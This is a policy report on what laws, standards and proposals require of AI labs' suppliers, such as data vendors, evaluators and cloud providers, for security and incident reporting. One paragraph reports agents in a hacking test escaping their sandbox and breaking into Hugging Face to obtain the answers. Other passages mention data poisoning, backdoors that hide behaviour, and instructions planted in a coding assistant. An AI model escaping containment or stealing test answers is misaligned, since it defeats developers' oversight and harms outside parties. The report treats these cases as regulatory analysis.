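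But the loss must come from a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A theft of the archive by people would not qualify, but a theft by a model acting on its own might if the loss passed $1 billion. A fall in the labs' share prices would not count towards that total.

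Neither the labs nor the supplier would therefore have to report the theft under any of the three laws. Even if someone stole weights from a cloud provider, the theft would not be reportable until it had led to an injury. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four categories require actual harm, and argues that labs should have to report model theft even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

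Similarly, if somebody used a contractor's stolen login to query an unreleased model, the lab would have to report the intrusion only if it led to one of the listed harms. The intruder would arguably not have accessed the model's weights, and the clause on weights requires an injury anyway.

Data poisoning may be the supplier failure most likely to meet the definition. Poisoned examples alter the weights, which might count as an unauthorised modification, though again someone would have to be hurt. A backdoor that made the model hide its behaviour from the lab could also fall under the deception clause, which requires no injury, but the lab would first have to find the backdoor.

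In July 2026 an incident at OpenAI showed how unclear the deception clause is. During an internal test of hacking ability, with the usual misuse filters switched off, agents built on two of OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena could not say with confidence that OpenAI had to report this, because it was debatable whether the agents had deceived anyone and even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI attack on an outside company is a borderline case, a conventional theft of files from a data supplier is well outside the definition.

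The reporting deadline runs from when the lab discovers an incident or, in New York and Illinois, when it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. No state law requires the supplier to tell the lab, so a supplier could wait a month to do so without breaking any of them. The report can be brief, but it must include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The California, New York and Illinois forms also ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but none is required to ask whether a supplier was involved.

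Members of the public may also file reports, so in principle a supplier's workers can. But the whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois laws protect employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an annotator working from home is unlikely to qualify for protection.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

European rules cover more supplier failures, though not the theft of a dataset by itself. The EU AI Act puts its main security duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes such risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the Act's *Recital 115*, providers should protect the model and its physical infrastructure throughout the model's life, taking account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft. Physical infrastructure includes data centres,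 so a lab that rents them has to consider its cloud provider's security. The threats listed in the recital concern the model, so it does not clearly cover an annotator's instructions or a supplier's files.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the detail in its chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing the code is voluntary and that a lab that does not sign can show by other means that it complies with the Act. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the chapter covers insider risks and physical security as well as computer security. The code's security measures include background checks on contractors who could reach unreleased weights, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. The data checks address the risk of poisoning, which the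 state laws' lists leave out.

The code's reporting rules are also broader. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the code calls for a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that the shortest deadline applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, is five days, whether or not anyone is injured.

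The theft of training data still fits these rules poorly. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers might count lost trade secrets as harm to property and the theft of workers' passports as a breach of the workers' rights, but a break-in at a supplier's file server is not a malfunction of an AI system. It also doesn't obviously involve the lab's model, as a breach in the code's category would.

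It would be a much stronger case if a thief used an evaluator's key to operate an unreleased model. The lab would then have to describe the chain of events and the root cause, which should reveal the supplier's role. Signatories must also give outside parties clear channels for reporting incidents and monitor media reports and incident databases. These measures help a lab learn about problems at a supplier, but they are no substitute for requiring the supplier to report them.

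The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin using its enforcement powers, all of which are aimed at the lab: demanding information or access, and recalling a model.

### Cybersecurity law for essential services

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, imposes an explicit supply-chain duty. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. These organisations must manage the security of their relationships with direct suppliers, taking account of each supplier's weaknesses and the quality of its security practices. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within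 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

Its test for an incident is much easier to meet than the one in the American state laws. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people or companies. A covered company that lost several customers' trade secrets would probably have to report the loss even if its service never stopped.

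Cloud providers, data-centre operators and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT systems) are on the list. The Commission's 2024 implementing rules go further for these companies and set out what their supplier contracts should contain where appropriate: security requirements, background checks, prompt notice of incidents, a right to audit, terms for subcontractors, and the return or destruction of data when the contract ends. These terms would be a reasonable model for a lab's own flow-down clauses.

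NIS2 does not list AI labs or firms that recruit people to write training data. A lab might still be covered, for example if a regulator decided that selling access to models through an API was a cloud service. That is arguable, because under the directive a cloud service has to give customers access to a pool of shared computing resources that can grow and shrink with demand. Even then, the lab's supply-chain duty would concern its direct suppliers, which would not include the makers of a library used in a supplier's software.

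Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers some of those software makers. From September 2026, it requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of its other requirements start in December 2027. The Act covers companies that sell products containing free code, but it exempts volunteers who publish such code outside any business activity.

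The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to widen the country's rules for essential services. As introduced, the bill would cover data centres and managed service providers, and would require a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. It would also let regulators designate an individual company as a critical supplier and so put security duties on it directly, a power that none of the AI laws contains.

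Yet the power would be of little use against a data supplier to AI labs. A regulator could designate a company only if it supplies an organisation that the rules already cover, a failure in its systems could disrupt that organisation's service, and the disruption would be likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. The bill does not name AI labs as a regulated sector. A theft of training data would also be unlikely to meet the disruption test, because the lab's models would keep running. A regulator could more easily designate a software or cloud company whose failure would stop hospitals or power companies from working.

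### Privacy law and the workers' passports

A data supplier's strictest legal duties probably concern its own workers' personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that decides why and how to use personal data is its controller. A data supplier is therefore the controller of the passports and interview recordings it collects to recruit people, and a lab that never sees them is not. The supplier must keep these records secure and report a breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the workers is high, it must also tell them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches. The GDPR applies to suppliers established in the EU and can also apply to American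 suppliers that offer their services to people there.

Under the GDPR, a lab that sends a supplier its users' conversations to label is normally the controller of that data, and the supplier is a processor, which handles it on the lab's instructions. The GDPR then dictates part of their contract. The processor must protect the data, tell the lab about any breach without undue delay, and get the lab's permission before using a subcontractor. It must also impose the same data-protection duties on that subcontractor, so the GDPR already requires a flow-down clause for personal data, including at fourth parties. These rules don't protect a lab's grading instructions unless the instructions contain personal data.

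American law on this subject varies by state. Every state requires companies to notify residents when certain personal data leaks. California also lets people, including job applicants and contractors, sue for set damages of roughly $100 to $800 each after a breach caused by poor security. This right covers passport numbers if the company stored them unencrypted with names. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of facial geometry. Ordinary photographs are exempt, but software that compares an applicant's face with a passport photograph may well create such a scan. The company must also protect the scan with reasonable care and eventually destroy it. Damages are $1,000 per person for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

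If a supplier lost the passport numbers of 10,000 Californians through poor security, the statutory damages would be between $1 million and $8 million. If it negligently scanned the faces of 10,000 people in Illinois without consent, it could owe $10 million even without a breach. The highest penalty for a single violation of the three state AI laws is $3 million, and only a large frontier developer can incur it. A data supplier therefore has a much stronger legal reason to guard its workers' passports than to guard the labs' training methods. If both are stored on the same servers, better security for one will often help protect the other, but privacy law gives the supplier no reason to tell a lab that its grading instructions have leaked.

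### Voluntary standards, and the labs' own frameworks

Government guidance on suppliers is more thorough than the law. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes *SP 800-161*, a long manual on managing security risk in supply chains. It advises organisations to assess suppliers before buying, put security requirements in contracts and agree in advance how a supplier will report a compromise. For many controls, it also tells buyers to have their main contractors pass the requirement down to subcontractors. NIST wrote the manual with federal agencies in mind, and private labs can choose how much of it to follow.

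Sherman thinks existing standards of this kind would deal with many of the risks to AI data. Sherman also proposes that organisations borrow the practice of "Know Your Supplier" by checking who their suppliers are and whether they have the right protections against both ordinary security risks and those specific to AI. Finance companies and exporters already make similar checks on the people they deal with.

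In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI. It covers weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously altered data and data drift, in which a model's input data gradually becomes different from its training data. Its advice includes tracking where data came from, signing it digitally, encrypting it and deleting it securely. Following this advice would help a data supplier, but the guidance does not require anyone to report a breach.

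*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), the guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate and released in October, pays more attention to the relationship between buyer and supplier. It advises organisations to raise security early, write requirements into contracts and set out which party is responsible for what. It also advises buyers to find out which vendors can see their data, how those vendors use it and whether any of it goes abroad. A lab could need some time to answer even the last question about a data supplier with workers in dozens of countries.

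The same guidance suggests looking for poisoning by training several models on different datasets, or on different parts of one dataset, and comparing them. A model that behaves unlike the others may have learned from bad data. A lab could hardly repeat its largest training run several times, but it could try the method on small models, leaving out each supplier's data in turn. If a backdoor required data from two suppliers, leaving out either supplier's data might make the odd behaviour disappear, which would at least show the lab whose data to examine.

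Some labs mention outside parties in their safety frameworks, mostly in connection with model weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to document how models under its stricter security standard would stay protected when run in a partner's environment. Google DeepMind's framework likewise ties its security levels to preventing theft of the weights. These commitments matter for cloud providers but do little for a company that holds only rubrics and training environments.

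The frameworks are also vague in general. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a lab with a low score may still be strict with its suppliers in practice.

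Wording like this matters more now that state law refers to the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues observe that it is still unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. A promise to review suppliers "as appropriate" would be particularly hard to enforce, because the lab could say it had judged no review appropriate.

### Which suppliers the rules bind

The table shows how these rules apply to each type of supplier. "Through the lab" means that the lab has a legal duty or a published commitment that it can pass on by contract. Any lab can also demand more than the law requires. Privacy laws apply where a supplier or its workers fall within their territory. The table covers the British bill as it was introduced.

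| Supplier type | Binds it directly | Reaches it through the lab | Does not normally reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | Privacy and biometric law, for workers' records | EU code's checks for tampered training data; GDPR contract terms if they label users' data | State AI laws; NIS2; British critical-supplier power |
| Builders of training environments | Privacy law, for any personal data | EU code's checks, where their tasks supply training data | State AI laws; NIS2; British critical-supplier power |
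| Evaluators | Privacy law, for their own records | EU duty to protect the model, if they have access before release | State AI laws' reporting duties; NIS2 |
| Individual contractors | Little beyond their contracts | EU code's background checks, if they could reach weights; Illinois audits of the lab's controls | State whistleblower protections; NIS2 |
| Early-access partners | NIS2, if they run essential services in the EU | EU duty to protect the model | State AI laws |
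| Software makers | Cyber Resilience Act, for commercial products sold in the EU | Little, unless the lab buys from them directly | State AI laws; most rules, for unpaid volunteers |
| Cloud providers | NIS2; GDPR, as processors | State framework duties on weights; EU duty to protect physical infrastructure | State AI laws' reporting duties |
| Analytics providers | GDPR and state privacy law | GDPR contract terms for customers' data | State AI laws; EU code's security chapter |

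## The case for making AI development a critical infrastructure sector

No current US law requires a data supplier to protect a lab's training methods, or to tell the lab when someone steals them. Some policy groups want the government to add AI to its official list of critical infrastructure, which includes power, water and banking. This designation would make a federal agency responsible for helping to protect the industry, but it would create fewer binding duties than the name suggests. The two proposals that think tanks published in summer 2026 would also leave out most of the labs' suppliers.

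### What the president would decide

The Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States that the incapacity or destruction" of them would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Presidents name the industries by directive; the act itself lists none. The current directive, National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22) of April 2024, names 16 sectors. Each sector has at least one lead agency, officially a sector risk management agency, which works with the sector's companies on threats and plans. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), leads half of the sectors.

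| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| CISA | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| DHS, with another department or agency | Transportation; government services and facilities |
| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |
| Treasury | Financial services |
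| Department of Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Department of Agriculture, with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| The Pentagon | Defence industrial base |

AI has no sector of its own, though an AI lab arguably belongs to information technology already. In a 2021 report to Congress, CISA proposed four tests for adding a sector:

- Its assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
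- Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect.
- Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage its risks.
- It would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

These tests are meant to inform the decision, and the president can ignore them.

NSM-22 also created a category of systemically important entities, individual organisations whose failure could cause cascading harm across the country. CISA keeps their names private. In November 2026 it was working on a similar list of about 100 vital companies for talks about hardening their systems. Starks (2026) explains in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* that a government working group first identified the companies with the most important functions. CISA then checked these against five to six years of intelligence on what foreign hackers seem to value and chose the companies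 that appeared in both.

A data supplier that keeps several labs' methods on its servers might well interest foreign hackers, but it would be hard to show that the economy depends on it. The supplier could still come up in the talks if a lab were on the list. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told Starks that to protect an important port, the agency would also have to talk to the port's energy and telecommunications providers.

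### What designation brings

According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, designated industries can get federal help, much of it free, including security software, assistance with responding to incidents and staying in operation, and threat intelligence tailored to them. A large lab can afford its own software and incident responders, but it cannot buy secret intelligence. If a spy agency learned that a foreign government was placing people at one of the lab's data suppliers, a warning would help the lab far more than free software would. A small nonprofit evaluator might benefit from both the software and the intelligence.

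Designation also gives an industry regular meetings with officials. For nearly two decades these meetings took place in a system of private councils, which the Trump administration abolished in March 2025. Smart Cities Dive reports that some industries then stopped discussing certain sensitive issues with the government. On 1 July 2026 DHS set up a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It provides for councils covering single sectors, cross-sector problems, industries that span several sectors, and regions. CISA runs the programme, approves members and can appoint others. DHS has authorised it for two years and can renew it.

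Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026), a summary of the official notice, describes the councils as advisory, so they cannot compel companies to act. They also lack the old system's liability protections, which had made companies confident that they could share information without trouble from regulators. A data supplier that had just lost the secrets of four customers would probably want such protection before sharing much about the breach.

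A company may be able to join CISA's new advisory council even if its industry is not a designated sector. AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure* notes that members can include organisations in emerging industries. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, writes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud providers, data centre operators and advanced technology firms have not fitted naturally into any existing sector, and that the new industry councils could include them. CISA could therefore invite labs, and perhaps their data suppliers, without waiting for the president to designate a sector. This weakens the argument from CISA's fourth test, because AI companies could get much of the coordination without being designated.

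The main legal duty would come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Covered companies will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. This duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 but missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported a new target, which CISA also missed. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only civilian federal agencies must report to CISA.

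Which companies must report will depend on the rule's details as well as the list of sectors. The 2024 draft covered companies in the existing sectors that were too big to count as small businesses, plus smaller ones that met special criteria. One criterion covered information technology companies that sell to the federal government, so some labs may have to report even if AI never becomes a sector. CIRCIA also may not automatically apply to a new sector, because the act refers to the sectors in a 2013 directive that NSM-22 has replaced. The final rule may cover fewer companies than the draft. Mascellino notes that many commenters asked CISA to narrow the scope and lighten the burden.

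### No enforceable standards without Congress

Designating a sector as critical infrastructure does not by itself create enforceable security standards. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the Washington think tank American Security Project, says that NSM-22 assigns each sector an agency "with authority to set minimum security requirements", but a presidential memorandum cannot give an agency powers that Congress has not granted. Where a sector has binding security rules, those rules come from other laws. The electricity grid has them because a 2005 law let federal regulators approve and enforce reliability standards.

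The water sector, which has been on the list for more than two decades, shows what can happen without such a law. In 2023 its lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, relied on older drinking-water law to tell states to check the cybersecurity of public water systems during routine inspections. Several states and water associations sued, an appeals court suspended the policy, and the agency withdrew it that October.

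Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would give AI companies a lead agency, intelligence briefings and perhaps a reporting duty, but by itself it would not add any obligation to keep intruders out. Supporters of designation seem to accept this limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, wants the president to designate AI but asks Congress separately for security baselines. *The Invisible Backbone*, which it published in August 2026, proposes that Congress direct CISA to form a task force that would audit AI data centres, then work with AI companies on enforceable standards for everything from chips to models.

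### Concentration, dependence and hostile states

Americans for Responsible Innovation's strongest argument is that a few companies build the models that many other products run on, so a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it. The models may also share flaws, because their training data overlaps substantially. NIST calls this an algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model or algorithm and may all fail in the same way at once.

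This point could also apply to data suppliers, though the think tank does not apply it to them. If one supplier sells poisoned examples to three labs, customers who switch between those labs' models may find the same fault in each. Competition between labs usually offers some protection against failure, but a shared supplier could remove it.

A single compromise might reach many users at once. In July 2025, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. The incident is good evidence that attackers can get into a widely used AI product through its distribution channel, but it is less clear how much harm the instructions would have done if they had worked.

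The think tank also argues that other critical sectors now depend on AI. Banks have used AI for more than a decade to detect fraud, power companies use it to monitor the grid, and the US armed forces have used it to choose targets in Iran. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional programmers said they used AI tools every day. AI in turn depends on other sectors. Data centres get their electricity through large transformers that can take months or years to replace, and losing even 0.1% of the data packets sent between machines can stall a training run.

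These examples show that AI is widely used, but not that vital services would stop without it. A bank might have to block payments if it lost its fraud detection, but losing a chatbot would only be an inconvenience. The 2001 definition is based on the consequences of a system's failure, so examples like fraud detection matter much more, and the think tank offers few of them. Its examples also concern models already in service, which would keep working even if every data supplier closed, though the next model might be late. It is even harder to establish whether a supplier breach could ever be debilitating.

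Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that private companies cannot defend themselves against hostile states alone. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf with drones, and no cloud provider has air defences. Labs have commercial reasons to protect their own property and their users' privacy, but the think tank says "that protection stops at the firm's perimeter".

That phrase describes the supplier problem well, although the think tank's main examples of what lies outside the perimeter are power lines and communication networks. When a supplier shared by several labs leaks data, each lab suffers only part of the harm. The rest falls on rival labs and, if a foreign state gets the data, on the country. A lab that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on checking the supplier. This is a sound reason for the government to act, but it doesn't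 settle whether the government should designate AI development as critical infrastructure. A law requiring labs to audit their suppliers would address the same problem.

The government can already share what it knows without designating AI development as critical infrastructure. In April 2026 the White House science office warned of large-scale campaigns to distil American models, which means training a rival model on their answers. It directed federal agencies to share information with AI companies and work with them on countermeasures. Designation could make such help more regular and give one agency the job of providing it.

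### A narrower sector for data centres

The American Security Project would designate only AI data centres as critical infrastructure, making them a 17th sector under CISA. Its main concern is keeping the data centres running through power cuts, cyberattacks, sabotage and war. It points out that no general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres, although stricter rules apply to facilities that host federal systems.

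Under this plan, CISA and NIST would publish minimum security standards that vary with a facility's size and the sensitivity of its work. DHS would apply the CIRCIA reporting rules to designated facilities. CISA and the agencies for water, energy and communications would map how data centres depend on those sectors, and would run joint exercises in which authorised hackers attack the systems. The think tank would limit the sector to the largest sites by using the threshold in a 2025 executive order on building permits, which applies to projects that add more than 100 megawatts of electrical load for AI.

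Data centres fit the 2001 definition better than AI development as a whole does, because an outage can stop services immediately and is visible to outsiders. Counting data centres above 100 megawatts is also much easier than deciding which companies "develop AI".

The narrower plan would protect cloud providers, the suppliers most likely to hold model weights. It would do nothing about a stolen contractor login, a poisoned dataset or the theft of instructions from a data supplier's servers, unless the attack began with a break-in at a large data centre, which is unlikely.

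### Whether an AI sector would include suppliers

The AI sector proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would include any organisation, facility or industry whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. The think tank divides the sector into model development, computing infrastructure, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI to users. Model development includes training, weights, "evaluation and alignment systems" and specialised software. The definition does not name training data or its suppliers, even though the think tank puts data poisoning first among the ways to attack AI.

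The table shows how both proposals would apply to the usual types of supplier. The entries for the broader proposal are interpretations of its definition, and a government lawyer could reach different conclusions.

| Supplier type | Broad AI sector (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | Data centre sector (American Security Project) |
|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | Not named; arguably covered by "training" | No |
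| Builders of training environments | Possibly, as makers of specialised software | No |
| Evaluators | Probably, since evaluation systems are named | No |
| Individual contractors | Only through the company they work for | Only those who work in a data centre |
| Early-access partners | Not as partners, though some already belong to another sector | No |
| Software makers | Only if they specialise in AI | No |
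| Cloud providers | Yes, for their AI computing | Yes, for large AI data centres |
| Analytics providers | No | No |

Mercor could plausibly fall inside or outside the broad sector. Its primary purpose could be described as training AI, since the great majority of its revenue comes from AI developers, or as recruiting experts and selling their work, since the labs do the training. The think tank would also include outside infrastructure that is built specifically for AI computation or becomes an inherent part of it. That rule would cover a power plant on a data centre's site, but not a company like Mercor, whose product is written by lawyers and doctors.

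Neither think tank proposes adding data suppliers. To add them, the government would have to decide which companies count, so an extra phrase in a presidential memorandum would not be enough. A test based on share of revenue would cover Mercor but miss a big translation agency that earns 5% of its income from labelling, even if the agency held the same kind of secrets. A better test might be whether a company holds a lab's unreleased models or unpublished instructions, or supplies material that goes directly into training. The government could apply that test only if labs disclosed who their suppliers are and what each can access, which labs now keep private.

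CISA would then have to fit these companies into its reporting rule. Mercor is far too large to count as a small business, so the size test in the 2024 draft would cover it once it belonged to a sector. That test would probably miss a small nonprofit evaluator such as METR, so CISA would need to write special criteria for small organisations with sensitive access. If CISA had to start a new round of rulemaking, labs and suppliers could wait years, as the companies under the current rule have. The rule would probably still not cover volunteers who maintain free software libraries.

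Coverage would expand what data suppliers must report. The state AI laws would not require anyone to report the theft of a supplier's archive, but CISA's draft counts a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt and the company's service keeps running. A covered supplier that lost several terabytes of labs' instructions would probably have three days to tell CISA.

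A data supplier that was breached would not have to tell the labs. CISA could warn other companies about the method of attack, which might be very useful if the cause was a corrupted library that they also used. But a lab would still depend on its contract with the supplier to find out which of its files had been taken. Covering data suppliers also would not require them to check identities better or to keep unreleased material off home laptops. To impose those requirements, Congress would have to pass a law on supplier security or give an agency the power to write rules. The audits proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation do not extend beyond data centres.

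### Space, biology and the doubts of former officials

Other proposals to add sectors to the list have failed. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission, recommended making space systems a sector. It argued that adversaries had already attacked and spied on them, and that other sectors relied on them. CISA had also suggested considering space and the bioeconomy, which uses biology to make products such as medicines and fuels. NSM-22 left both out in 2024. Senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

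Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators, including the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission, while no federal authority manages AI's risks on the scale required. It adds that AI faces dangers other sectors don't, such as poisoned training data, stolen weights and the spread of one model's flaws to many products.

This is a fairly good answer to the bioeconomy precedent, at least for threats to models. It is a weaker answer to the space precedent, because officials rejected a space sector partly because they thought other sectors had absorbed space, and the think tank itself argues that AI has become part of nearly everything. The claim of unique dangers also fits labs better than their suppliers. Data poisoning is specific to AI, but a staffing company in any industry can lose passports, passwords and customers' confidential files.

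Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, predicts that agencies would fight over who leads an AI sector. He told CyberScoop that the attempt to create a space sector became "as complicated as trying to find an owner", because every agency had to agree on the choice. The Commerce and Treasury departments have been prominent in the Trump administration's AI policy and might not want to yield to CISA. The body that resolves overlaps between agencies works by consensus, according to CISA's *Federal Senior Leadership Council Charter* (2024), so a determined department could cause delays there.

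Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the August report, argues that CISA should lead the sector because it already leads eight others, has a legal mission to protect infrastructure and is used to problems that cross industries. These are good reasons, but they may not persuade a department that wants the job. The president could settle the matter by signing a memorandum that names the lead, but would have to consider it important enough to act.

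Hayden doesn't oppose treating AI as critical infrastructure, and he expects frontier models to be covered one day, either in their own sector or in an existing one such as information technology. He also said that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. If so, CISA could start with the leading labs and a few of their largest shared suppliers, without a fight over creating a 17th sector. It would still only offer them help and a seat at meetings, and wouldn't set rules for them.

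Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually. He worries that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning", so telling AI to work like the others would not mean much. The sectors' security plans support his point. NSM-22 calls for an update every two years, but Senator Mark Warner's office said that some plans had gone more than a decade without one, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise*. Warner's bill would make CISA and the other lead agencies update every plan within a year and review it every two years after that.

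Americans for Responsible Innovation does not reply directly to Kolasky's point. Its closest response is to ask Congress to build up the government's capacity to coordinate and share threat information. CISA may need that capacity before it takes on another industry. In September 2026, it was still trying to fill hundreds of critical posts (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). In its October strategic plan, CISA promises guidance on the risks of depending on outside companies, which could help both labs and suppliers, but the plan mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*).

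## The case for binding the labs and passing duties down by contract

Congress could make each lab legally responsible for the security of its data and models wherever they go, including when it sends them to suppliers. The lab would then bind its suppliers through flow-down clauses, which pass its security duties on by contract, and the suppliers would bind their own subcontractors. Congress would not have to decide which suppliers belong to a critical infrastructure sector, and a regulator would need to deal with only a handful of labs.

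A lab knows much more about its suppliers than a regulator could easily find out. It knows which projects are routine and which would reveal its next model, and who still has a key they no longer need. It also has bargaining power over many suppliers. Mercor, for example, depends on AI developers for most of its revenue, so it could hardly refuse a security demand they all made. A contract can also bind a foreign supplier that an American regulator has no power over.

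Labs can already write such contracts, so the argument for a law rests on their incentives. Suppose a yearly audit of a data supplier costs $2 million and cuts the annual chance of a breach from 3% to 1%. (All these figures are illustrative.) If a breach would cost the lab $50 million, the audit saves it 2% of that on average, or $1 million, and is not worth buying. But if the breach would also cost other labs and the public $100 million, the audit saves $3 million in all and is worth paying for.

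A law could fine the lab after a breach, but the fine would have to exceed $50 million to make the audit worth its cost. A much smaller fine would work if the lab owed it for skipping the audit, whether or not a breach followed. Skipping the audit saves the lab a net $1 million, so a fine slightly above that is enough if the regulator always notices, and one just over $2 million is enough if it notices half the time. The three state AI laws cap fines at $1 million to $3 million per violation, which is about right for a missed audit but far too little for a breach. Fining the lab only for known breaches would also give it less reason to look for them.

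### RAND's four ways to govern lab security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes four ways to strengthen security at labs, based on seven existing US regimes and 17 interviews. It rates how well each approach would limit the burden on industry. The table reverses that rating, so "high" means a heavy burden.

| Approach | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden |
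|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress passes a law, and a new institute in the Commerce Department inspects labs, tests their defences and can fine or suspend them | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Labs meet standards, scaled to the sensitivity of the data, so that they can sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, outside auditors check the labs that join, and a public register lists those that pass | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
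| Self-regulation with collaboration | Labs choose their own measures, and the government shares intelligence and helps to test defences and vet staff | Low | Low | Low |

Government-enforced standards get the highest security rating because they would cover every developer of high-risk models and could be strict enough to resist state hackers. A scheme for federal suppliers would cover only labs that want government business, and some might give it up if the rules were too strict. An industry consortium could similarly lose members if its rules were too strict, though labs might follow rules more willingly if they had helped write them.

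Mitch and colleagues write that the choice should depend on how dangerous decision-makers think AI is and whether they expect the market to make labs secure enough, rather than recommending one option. Someone who thinks stolen models could cause a catastrophe has good reason to accept the heavy burden of government standards, while someone who doubts this may prefer a lighter scheme.

The ratings were made with labs in mind and may not apply to suppliers. Mitch and colleagues started from measures to protect model weights. They think their approaches could also help secure training data, but they leave the detailed controls for later. A government standard that applied only inside the lab could deserve its "high" rating for security without making a data supplier's servers any more secure. Whichever approach a government chose, it would need to add a rule about what happens to information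 after it leaves the lab.

### How the Pentagon's rules reach subcontractors

American defence contractors already work under such a rule. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sets three levels of security, and the level a company needs depends on the information it will hold.

| Level | What the company holds | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information that is not public, such as delivery schedules | 15 basic measures | The company itself, every year |
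| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as many technical drawings | 110 measures from a NIST standard | The company itself or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information in the most sensitive programmes | The same 110 and 24 more | Pentagon assessors, every three years, after an outside assessor has checked the 110 |

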